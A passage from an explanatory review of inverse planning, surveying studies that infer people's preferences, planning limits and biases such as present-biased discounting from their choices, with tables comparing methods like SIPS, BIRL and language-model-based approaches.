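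A known bias can also help an observer infer preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her move doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The essay problem works in the same way. Students who don't discount write at once for every reward from 2 to 8 on the grid, whereas a Naive discounter with k = 2 behaves differently at 3, 4 and 5. An observer who knows her k therefore learns more about what the essay is worth to her than he would if she didn't discount, but only if he has her bias right.

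### Designing the task

Researchers can wait for revealing situations, or they can choose a task that creates them. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) score a task by simulating agents with different weaknesses, running the inference on each simulated record, and measuring how much uncertainty it removes on average. They use an experiment called Mouselab-MDP, in which a player clicks to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree, paying 1 per click, and then picks a path. The clicks show which rewards she looked at before she chose.

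The simulated players plan one, two or three steps ahead and remember only the last two or the last five rewards they uncovered. The trees branch in two at each point. This table gives the share of simulated records from which exact inference named the right player:

| Depth of the tree | Planning horizon only (three possibilities) | Horizon and memory together (six possibilities) |
|---|---|---|
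| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.883 |
| 6 | 0.720 | – |

In the smallest tree the players all behave alike, so the program does no better than guessing. Deeper trees make the kinds of player easier to tell apart but take more clicks. A tree of depth 5 gave the most information about five of the six kinds of player, but the most information per click came from a depth of 3 for four kinds and 4 for the other two. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the best tree depends on the player and on whether the researcher cares more about accuracy or the player's time.

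Some of their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In a smaller test, the tree of depth 4 identified every player and the tree of depth 5 identified only five-sixths of them. But all the scores in that test are multiples of a sixth, which suggests it used one record for each of the six kinds of player, so the two trees may differ by a single record. They also report that the smallest tree always identifies the simplest player, with a horizon of 1 and the shorter memory, and take this to mean that small tasks suit simple players. But the tree's average score over all six kinds is 0.167, so it must never identify the other five. A program that always named the same player would get the same score.

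Ranking the tasks by tree depth also worked exactly as well as Dubey and colleagues' method, though they expect this simple rule to fail when tasks differ in more than size. The players were all simulated, and the observer knew their rewards in advance. The study shows how to find a task that measures someone's planning. To infer what the person values, the observer would have to apply those measurements to a task with unknown rewards and assume, as Shah and colleagues do, that people plan the same way in both tasks.

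### Signs to look for

A ridge in the posterior is the clearest sign that two parameters can compensate for each other. It appears when you plot them together, but can be invisible when you plot each one alone. In the essay problem, the average reward was 6.25, but it is 4 if you fix k at 2 and 7 if you fix k at 4, because the data constrain only a combination of reward and k. The ridge also suggests a next step, which is to find a choice for which the predictions differ along the ridge. Every pair of utilities in which the donut is worth 1 plus a third of the dinner fits the woman who chooses on the day, but these pairs give different predictions of what she would order a day ahead.

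A posterior that stays close to the prior is another sign that the data can't separate bias from preference. Comparing the two for each parameter separately helps, because the data may be informative about noise but not about utility. The comparison should also cover the whole record, since an estimate can move a long way and come back, as the Optimal model's estimate of the essay's reward did. Someone who saw only the final estimate might think the data had been uninformative, when they had contradicted the model.

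A jump in the noise estimate, like the one in that model when the student finally wrote her essay, is suspicious because a person's general reliability rarely changes overnight. There are other ways to detect when noise is standing in for a missing bias. You can fit α separately to different parts of someone's life, and be suspicious if Fred seems careful about his bills but random about cigarettes. You can check whether the best α is at the edge of the grid, as it was for the softmax planner in the maze with the gems. You can also check whether the mistakes repeat, since eight supposed errors in a row probably have a cause that the planner leaves out.

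None of these signs appears in the simplest version of Fred's case, where the observer records only his cigarettes. A model in which he likes smoking then fits almost perfectly, with little noise, a narrow posterior and no sensitivity to the prior. His nicotine patches would show that this model is wrong, but a few patches among thousands of cigarettes barely change its overall score, so the observer needs to score them separately.

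## Whether the approach works beyond toy problems

The online book's restaurant map has twenty squares, and its essay problem has nine days. Inferring what Fred values from a year of his life would require a planner that can handle his job, bills, pharmacy and friends as well as his cigarettes. Several groups have extended inverse planning to much larger problems, but usually by leaving out something needed to infer Fred's preferences. Some infer which goal an agent is pursuing but not how much the agent values it, and others model a weakness unrelated to temptation.

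### What grows with the problem

The observer has to solve a separate planning problem for every candidate agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists do this. The simplest method estimates the value of being in each state and improves the estimates in repeated sweeps. Each sweep takes about A × S² operations, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With four moves, a sweep takes about 1,600 operations for the restaurant map and 400 million for a town with 10,000 street corners.

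That count assumes that any state can lead to any other. From a street corner you can reach only a few others, so a program can skip nearly all of the work, and a big map isn't a serious obstacle by itself. But the number of states also multiplies with everything else that affects a choice. If hunger, money and tiredness each have ten levels, 10,000 corners become ten million states. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid it in the hardest problems with continuous variables.

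The number of states grows even faster when the model includes the agent's beliefs. Suppose a town has twenty restaurants and Carla learns whether each is open only by reading the sign on its door. For each restaurant, she knows that it's open, knows that it's closed, or hasn't looked. That gives 3<sup>20</sup> possible combinations of what she knows, about 3.5 billion, for every corner she could be standing on.

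Someone also has to write the world model, meaning the map, the possible actions and their results. Errors in this model lead to errors about preferences, as with the observer who wrongly thinks that Fred's pharmacy sells an effective treatment. A programmer can check a map of twenty squares by eye, but not a model of a whole household.

Large problems are still feasible when the planner is simple. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Google Maps in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a model of route preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent, and Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, add that the model matched real routes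 at least as well when its drivers planned only ten steps ahead as when they planned without limit. But the ten-step limit was the same for every driver, and the study inferred what people like about roads but did not examine whether anyone regretted their route.

### Planning only as far as necessary

An observer can infer an agent's goals with much less computation by assuming that the agent limits its own computation too. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a random limit, which averages 38 states with the paper's usual settings. The agent then heads for a promising state it found during the search, and plans again only when it gets there or something unexpected happens. Because the search is noisy, the agent sometimes pursues a poor plan.

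The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan that an agent with that goal might have made. Whenever the agent moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It runs the planner only for guesses whose plans have run out, so it never has to compute the best action for every state.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (BIRL), which solves the whole planning problem for each goal and assumes softmax choice. The four test domains were a taxi on a grid, a maze with locked doors and gems like the one Alanqary and colleagues showed their judges, lettered blocks that spell words, and an attacker breaking into computer servers. The accuracy columns show how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the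 agent's moves.

| Problem | Goals | States | Accuracy, SIPS | Accuracy, BIRL | Seconds per move, SIPS | Seconds per move, BIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors and gems | 3 | about 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 154 |
| Blocks | 5 | about 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.91 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 64 |
| Server attacks | 20 | about 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.87 | 0.05 | 28 | 1,069 |

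On the gems and servers problems, BIRL did no better than guessing because it was still far from a solution when it reached its limit of 250,000 updates. SIPS visited about 13,000 states. Going through 10<sup>30</sup> states once would take about 30 trillion years at a billion states a second.

The taxi problem was small enough that solving everything in advance was faster and more accurate than SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a version of BIRL that was given the states the agent would visit, information no real observer would have. By the three-quarter mark, this version was more accurate than SIPS on all four problems. So for identifying the right goal, the main advantage of SIPS is that it needs less computation.

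SIPS's model of planning does seem closer than BIRL's to how people judge failed attempts. Eight people watched ten walks through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and their judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the better-informed version of BIRL. Five more people acted out the tasks, 30 times each. From their moves, SIPS ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. These were pilot studies, but they are among the few tests of inverse planning on real people's sequences of actions.

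SIPS picks a goal from a short list that the programmer supplies. It could infer that Alice was probably heading for the café, and later that she was probably heading for a donut. It doesn't estimate how much more she values one than the other, which an adviser would need to know.

Temptation would also be hard to add. Suppose Alice has k = 2 and her search at the start reaches as far as the café. She then follows her plan past D2's door without comparing the donut and the café again, so she never gives in. Skalse and Abate would call her a resolute agent. To give in, she would have to replan at every step, and the algorithm would lose much of what it saves by reusing plans.

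### Inferring how far ahead someone looks

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much computation an agent does when planning, which they call its inference budget. Their example uses two mazes, each with an orange star and a blue star. The agent goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the route to the orange star is harder to work out, though not a longer one. Softmax can't explain the change, because its errors depend only on what each option is worth, and each star is worth the same in both mazes.

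A new parameter usually multiplies the number of agents on the grid, as the myopia bound did in the essay problem. Jacob and colleagues avoid a separate planning run for each value of the new parameter by using planners that can stop at any time and still give an answer. A search that looks twenty moves ahead also produces an answer at every shorter depth, so a single run gives the choices of twenty agents who look from one to twenty moves ahead.

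Jacob and colleagues first tested this on five simulated agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves, in a maze with five exits of unknown value. The inferred budgets were almost exactly right. The model predicted 44 per cent of moves, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model with a fitted noise level. A random guess among four directions would be right about a quarter of the time, though, so the softmax model was a weak baseline. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits. The agents also chose partly at random, which no model could have predicted. Still, the budgets were easier to recover than the values, which are what preference inference is meant to find.

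Two other tests used data from real people. In a colour game, a speaker sees three patches and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. Someone may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is more purple. The budget is the number of times the players reason about each other's reasoning, and the data cover 46,994 rounds in 948 games. In the last test, the model predicts moves in chess games between people, and the budget is the length of the search. Across the three tasks, the budget model did at least as well as softmax, and the budgets correlated with the players' skill, their partners' skill and the difficulty of the task.

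In both games, the researcher already knows that the players want to win or to be understood. The human data therefore support measuring limited planning when the values are known, but Fred's values and planning are both in question.

Dubey and colleagues simulate many agents, compute the exact posterior for each simulated record, and train a neural network to produce that posterior directly. After training, each new record takes one pass through the network. The exact computation still has to be done up front to create the training examples. In their task, exact planning also takes exponentially more computation as the agent looks further ahead, and they trained on agents that look at most three steps ahead.

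### Foresight on the road

Kim and colleagues infer people's reward and how far ahead they look from their behavior in two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people steered a pedestrian across a road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The researchers trained several artificial agents that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 at the crossing and from 12 to 24 on the highway, where 24 steps last 4.8 seconds. To learn the reward, they trained one network to tell people's moves from the agents' while the agents learned to make the two harder to tell apart. Another network then learned which mixture of agents best predicts what people do in each situation.

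The next table gives the share of moves in new episodes for which each model's most probable action was the one the person took.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, unlimited foresight | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| Reward, one fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Reward, depth fixed within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Reward, depth varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

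Modeling people as having limited foresight improves predictions, and letting that foresight vary from moment to moment improves them more. But direct imitation, which copies people's moves without modeling what they want, predicts best on both tasks. On the highway, so does a simple rule based on the time left before a collision. Like the tobacconist, someone who only needs a forecast doesn't need to know the reward.

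The learned reward differs from the behaviour. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing into ten kinds of situation by the pedestrian's position and how close the cars were. The reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, but in six of them people stood still more often than they stepped forward, because they wanted to cross but had to wait.

However, adding limited foresight hardly changed the inferred rewards. The rewards inferred with and without it correlated at about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway, while two runs of the same method correlated only slightly better, at 0.80 to 0.88. In these tasks, modeling limited foresight improved predictions of people's moves much more than it changed the rewards inferred for them. Nobody has an independent measure of the participants' rewards, so the study can't show which version is more accurate.

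The researchers also compared the inferred depth with questionnaires. People whose foresight varied more reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but the link weakened to −0.23 and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for how well people scored. On the highway, impulsive people changed their foresight more when another car was near, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. But that measure of change agreed only weakly between training runs, so the result needs repeating.

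Each of these agents discounts exponentially and has a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond its horizon, so its preferences don't reverse as a reward comes near. Its short foresight is therefore different from temptation.

### What a driver leaves out

Someone may also plan well with an incomplete picture. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a simulated driver first decides which objects to think about and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of choosing a set of objects C is

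P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

where V(C) is how well the resulting plan would really turn out, |C| is the number of objects to keep in mind, and H(C) is the bias. A driver from southern California might have a negative H for ice.

The researchers tested the approach in a small grid world, with 1,000 simulated drivers who each made 125 trips over 25 road layouts. They recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars poorly. Hitting a parked car ends the trip and carries a penalty of 100, compared with 10 for a cone, so drivers pay attention to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, which makes the bias hard to detect.

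They also checked whether a standard model with a different reward could explain the same behaviour. They took a driver who overlooks ice and fitted a model of a driver who notices everything but may enjoy driving on ice, with its own noise and discount rate. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. The fitted driver crossed only the first, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. No reward for driving on ice reproduced the original behaviour, so in this case behaviour was enough to distinguish a bias from a preference.

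For realistic roads, the researchers used a single neural network already trained to drive. Hiding a car from the network makes it behave like a driver who ignores that car, without a new planning problem to solve. They chose ten scenes from the Waymo recordings and simulated 215 drivers with different biases. The method needed at least 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, to settle on an answer, and with that much data it recovered the biases reliably.

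The other cars in those scenes followed paths that real drivers had taken, but the biased driver was always simulated. Each simulated driver attended to a single vehicle for the whole trip, and the observer knew the reward in advance. The researchers leave inference about people, and joint inference of rewards and biases, to future work.

### Letting a language model write the model

Most of these systems still need a person to write a formal model of the world. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead. Given a description of a scene, the language model writes a formal version of the objects and rules, then lists the agent's possible goals, beliefs, rewards and costs. An inference engine that extends SIPS then performs the Bayesian inference. If the instructions for the maze change so that each door needs two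 keys, the language model rewrites the rules without a programmer's help.

The test covered 235 scenes, including food trucks on a campus, an astronaut crossing difficult terrain, and variations on the maze with gems. The system's answers correlated better with human judgements than those of much larger language models that answered directly. The language model was useful for writing the formal description, but running the inference also mattered, since results were significantly worse when the model wrote the description and then answered the question itself.

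The system discards any description that fails to run, but one that runs can still get the rules wrong. The agents it writes can have false beliefs, but they choose by softmax and pursue their goals efficiently, so they can't show weakness of will. A programmer could also ask for a Naive discounter, but which weaknesses count as plausible would then depend on the everyday psychology in the language model's training text. Human judges raise the same problem, since the model and the judges may share the same wrong explanation of why Alice stops at D2.

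*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the idea to a real robot arm. From one to three demonstrations of a task, a model that handles both images and text proposes Python programs that represent the demonstrator's goal, such as putting the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program were right, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. The robot then carries out the best program in a new scene. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of planning without this scoring after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. The demonstrators were trying to show the robot what they wanted, which makes their intentions much easier to infer than Alice's.

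Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, go further and remove the planner. Their method, ROTE, asks a language model for short Python programs that reproduce an agent's behaviour directly, such as "patrol the border" or "put toys on chairs". It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, with a higher prior for shorter ones. Each program predicts one action with probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, each move that one program predicts correctly and another doesn't multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.9 / 0.025, or 36, so a few moves can be enough to choose between them.

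Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid world and on a household simulator, where it was up to 50 per cent more accurate than competing methods. In the grid world it also predicted the moves of real people as accurately as other people did. The artificial agents in the grid world followed ten hand-written scripts, which favours a method that looks for scripts, but that objection doesn't apply to the human players or the household robots.

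For Alice, the ideal ROTE program would be "walk north, turn left at D2, eat". It would predict her walk perfectly but contain no information about whether she would rather have reached the café. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner of the same form, which ignores its reward function. They present it as a warning about inferring values, whereas Jha and colleagues use this form because they want predictions.

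A language model can also replace the planner inside the Bayesian calculation. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to estimate how probable each action would be for someone with a given goal and belief. They multiply these estimates as they would a planner's softmax probabilities. They also train a small model on household examples and use it to correct a large one. If training triples the small model's probability for an action, the method triples the large model's weight for that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

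The test has 600 questions about 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment, with about 36 actions in each. The method answered 81.3 per cent correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent for people. Without the correction, a model with 405 billion parameters scored 69 per cent and one with 8 billion scored 65 per cent, so increasing size alone helped little. Newer language models would probably do better on all of these tests.

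This avoids the computation that planning requires, but it also removes the planner's parameters. The probabilities may reflect human impatience, since they come from a model trained on human writing, but there is no parameter k to set to zero. To find out what Alice would choose without temptation, an observer needs a planner that represents temptation separately.

### How economists do it

Economists have inferred preferences from real sequences of choices for decades without probabilistic programs, using a method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that this method uses essentially the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods solve a planning problem for each candidate utility function, usually produce softmax choice probabilities, and look for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable.

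Evans and colleagues treat the randomness in the softmax formula as error, whereas economists assume that the person chooses optimally and that the researcher can't see some of her reasons. If Tom goes to the Italian restaurant one night in ten, Evans and colleagues would treat those nights as mistakes, while an economist would conclude that something made the Italian restaurant better on those nights. Both would fit the same α, but they would disagree about whether Tom would benefit from having the French restaurant chosen for him every night.

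Economists also use the inferred utilities to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a model of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that past data couldn't show what a cut would do. The researchers inferred what buyers wanted and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

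Present bias could distort such results. Suppose a car costs 2 more than its rival but saves 0.5 on fuel in each of the next five years. A buyer with no bias gains 0.5 by choosing it. A present-biased buyer who multiplies all future savings by β = 0.7 values them at 1.75 and refuses. An economist who assumes no bias will infer that the buyer dislikes something about the economical car, and may then wrongly conclude that a policy pushing him towards it makes him worse off.

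An economist who suspects present bias can add β to the same joint inference and estimate it together with the utilities. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, review laboratory and field evidence and regard preference reversals, procrastination and naivety about it as well documented. They are more cautious about what causes these behaviors, which matters when estimating β from a record of choices.

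Choices about money are poor evidence of discounting, for instance, because β and k apply to pleasures and pains, not to payments. A woman who can have $70 in seven days or $80 in eight should wait for the $80, however impatient she is, if she can borrow for a day at less than 14 per cent, because she can spend the borrowed money in the meantime. If she takes the $70, she may have no credit or may not trust the person paying. Choices about food or effort are better evidence, but their utilities are unknown, so the observer again has to infer everything at once.

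Ericson and Laibson also avoid the word "bias". They call a preference "present-focused" if someone is more likely to choose an immediate pleasure today than she would be if all the consequences came later. Discounting with β is one of several causes. In other models, resisting a tempting option is unpleasant while it is in front of you, and the person's preferences never reverse. Beth's loop would fit such a model, because she would be avoiding the discomfort of walking past the donuts. If that is her reason, the discomfort really does make her worse off, and an observer who treats it as a distortion will misjudge what is good for her.

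Their open questions include why people pay so little to restrict their future choices, even in experiments designed to measure this. People may be naive about their own weakness, but paying little doesn't show that they are, since even the Sophisticated woman would pay only about four cents to secure the $80.

### What each system has recovered

| Work | What it infers | Weakness it models | Largest problem | Whose behaviour |
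|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, 2016 | Utilities, beliefs, noise, discounting | Hyperbolic discounting, false beliefs | Small restaurant map | Invented, with human judges |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A goal from a list | Limited, noisy planning | Server attacks, 10<sup>30</sup> states | Simulated, plus five people on two smaller problems |
| Jacob and colleagues | Inference budget, and exit values in the maze | Limited computation | Chess | Simulated in the maze, real in chess and the colour game |
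| Kim and colleagues | Reward and depth of foresight | Foresight that varies with the situation | Simulated road and highway | 52 and 47 real people |
| *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* | Attention biases, with the reward known | Overlooking objects | Ten recorded road scenes | Simulated |
| Ying and colleagues | Goals, rewards, beliefs, costs | False beliefs, noise | Grid scenes | Invented, with human judges |
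| Zandonati and colleagues | The aim of a demonstration | Noisy planning and movement | Real robot arm | One to three demonstrations per task |
| Jha and colleagues | A program that predicts actions | None as such | Household simulator | Simulated, plus real people in a grid world |
| Zhang and colleagues | Goals and beliefs | False beliefs | Videos of a simulated apartment | Simulated |
| Google Maps study, as described by Rawat and Rust | Route preferences | One fixed horizon for everyone | 110 million trips | Real drivers |

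No system in the table recovers utilities from people whose preferences reverse over time in a rich sequential task. A single search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found none either, though an example may exist elsewhere, most likely in economics. Kim and colleagues come closest, with real people, an unknown reward and a model of limited planning, but their task included no temptations.

The computation needed to simulate a discounter isn't the main reason for this gap. Over a hundred steps, a planner with a delay index has to work out about fifty times as many choices as one without, but SIPS or a trained network saves far more computation than this adds.

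Suitable data are harder to get. Each attempt at Kim and colleagues' crossing lasts at most 30 seconds, too short for anyone to make a resolution and break it. Comparing Alice's morning orders with her evening walks could reveal a reversal, but a researcher would have to collect such pairs of choices over days or weeks, with stakes that matter to the chooser. The researcher also needs another way to learn what the person values, to check whether the inferred utilities are right. In simulated studies, researchers know the values because they chose them, and studies of real people mostly use games with an agreed aim, but neither solution is available for someone like Fred.
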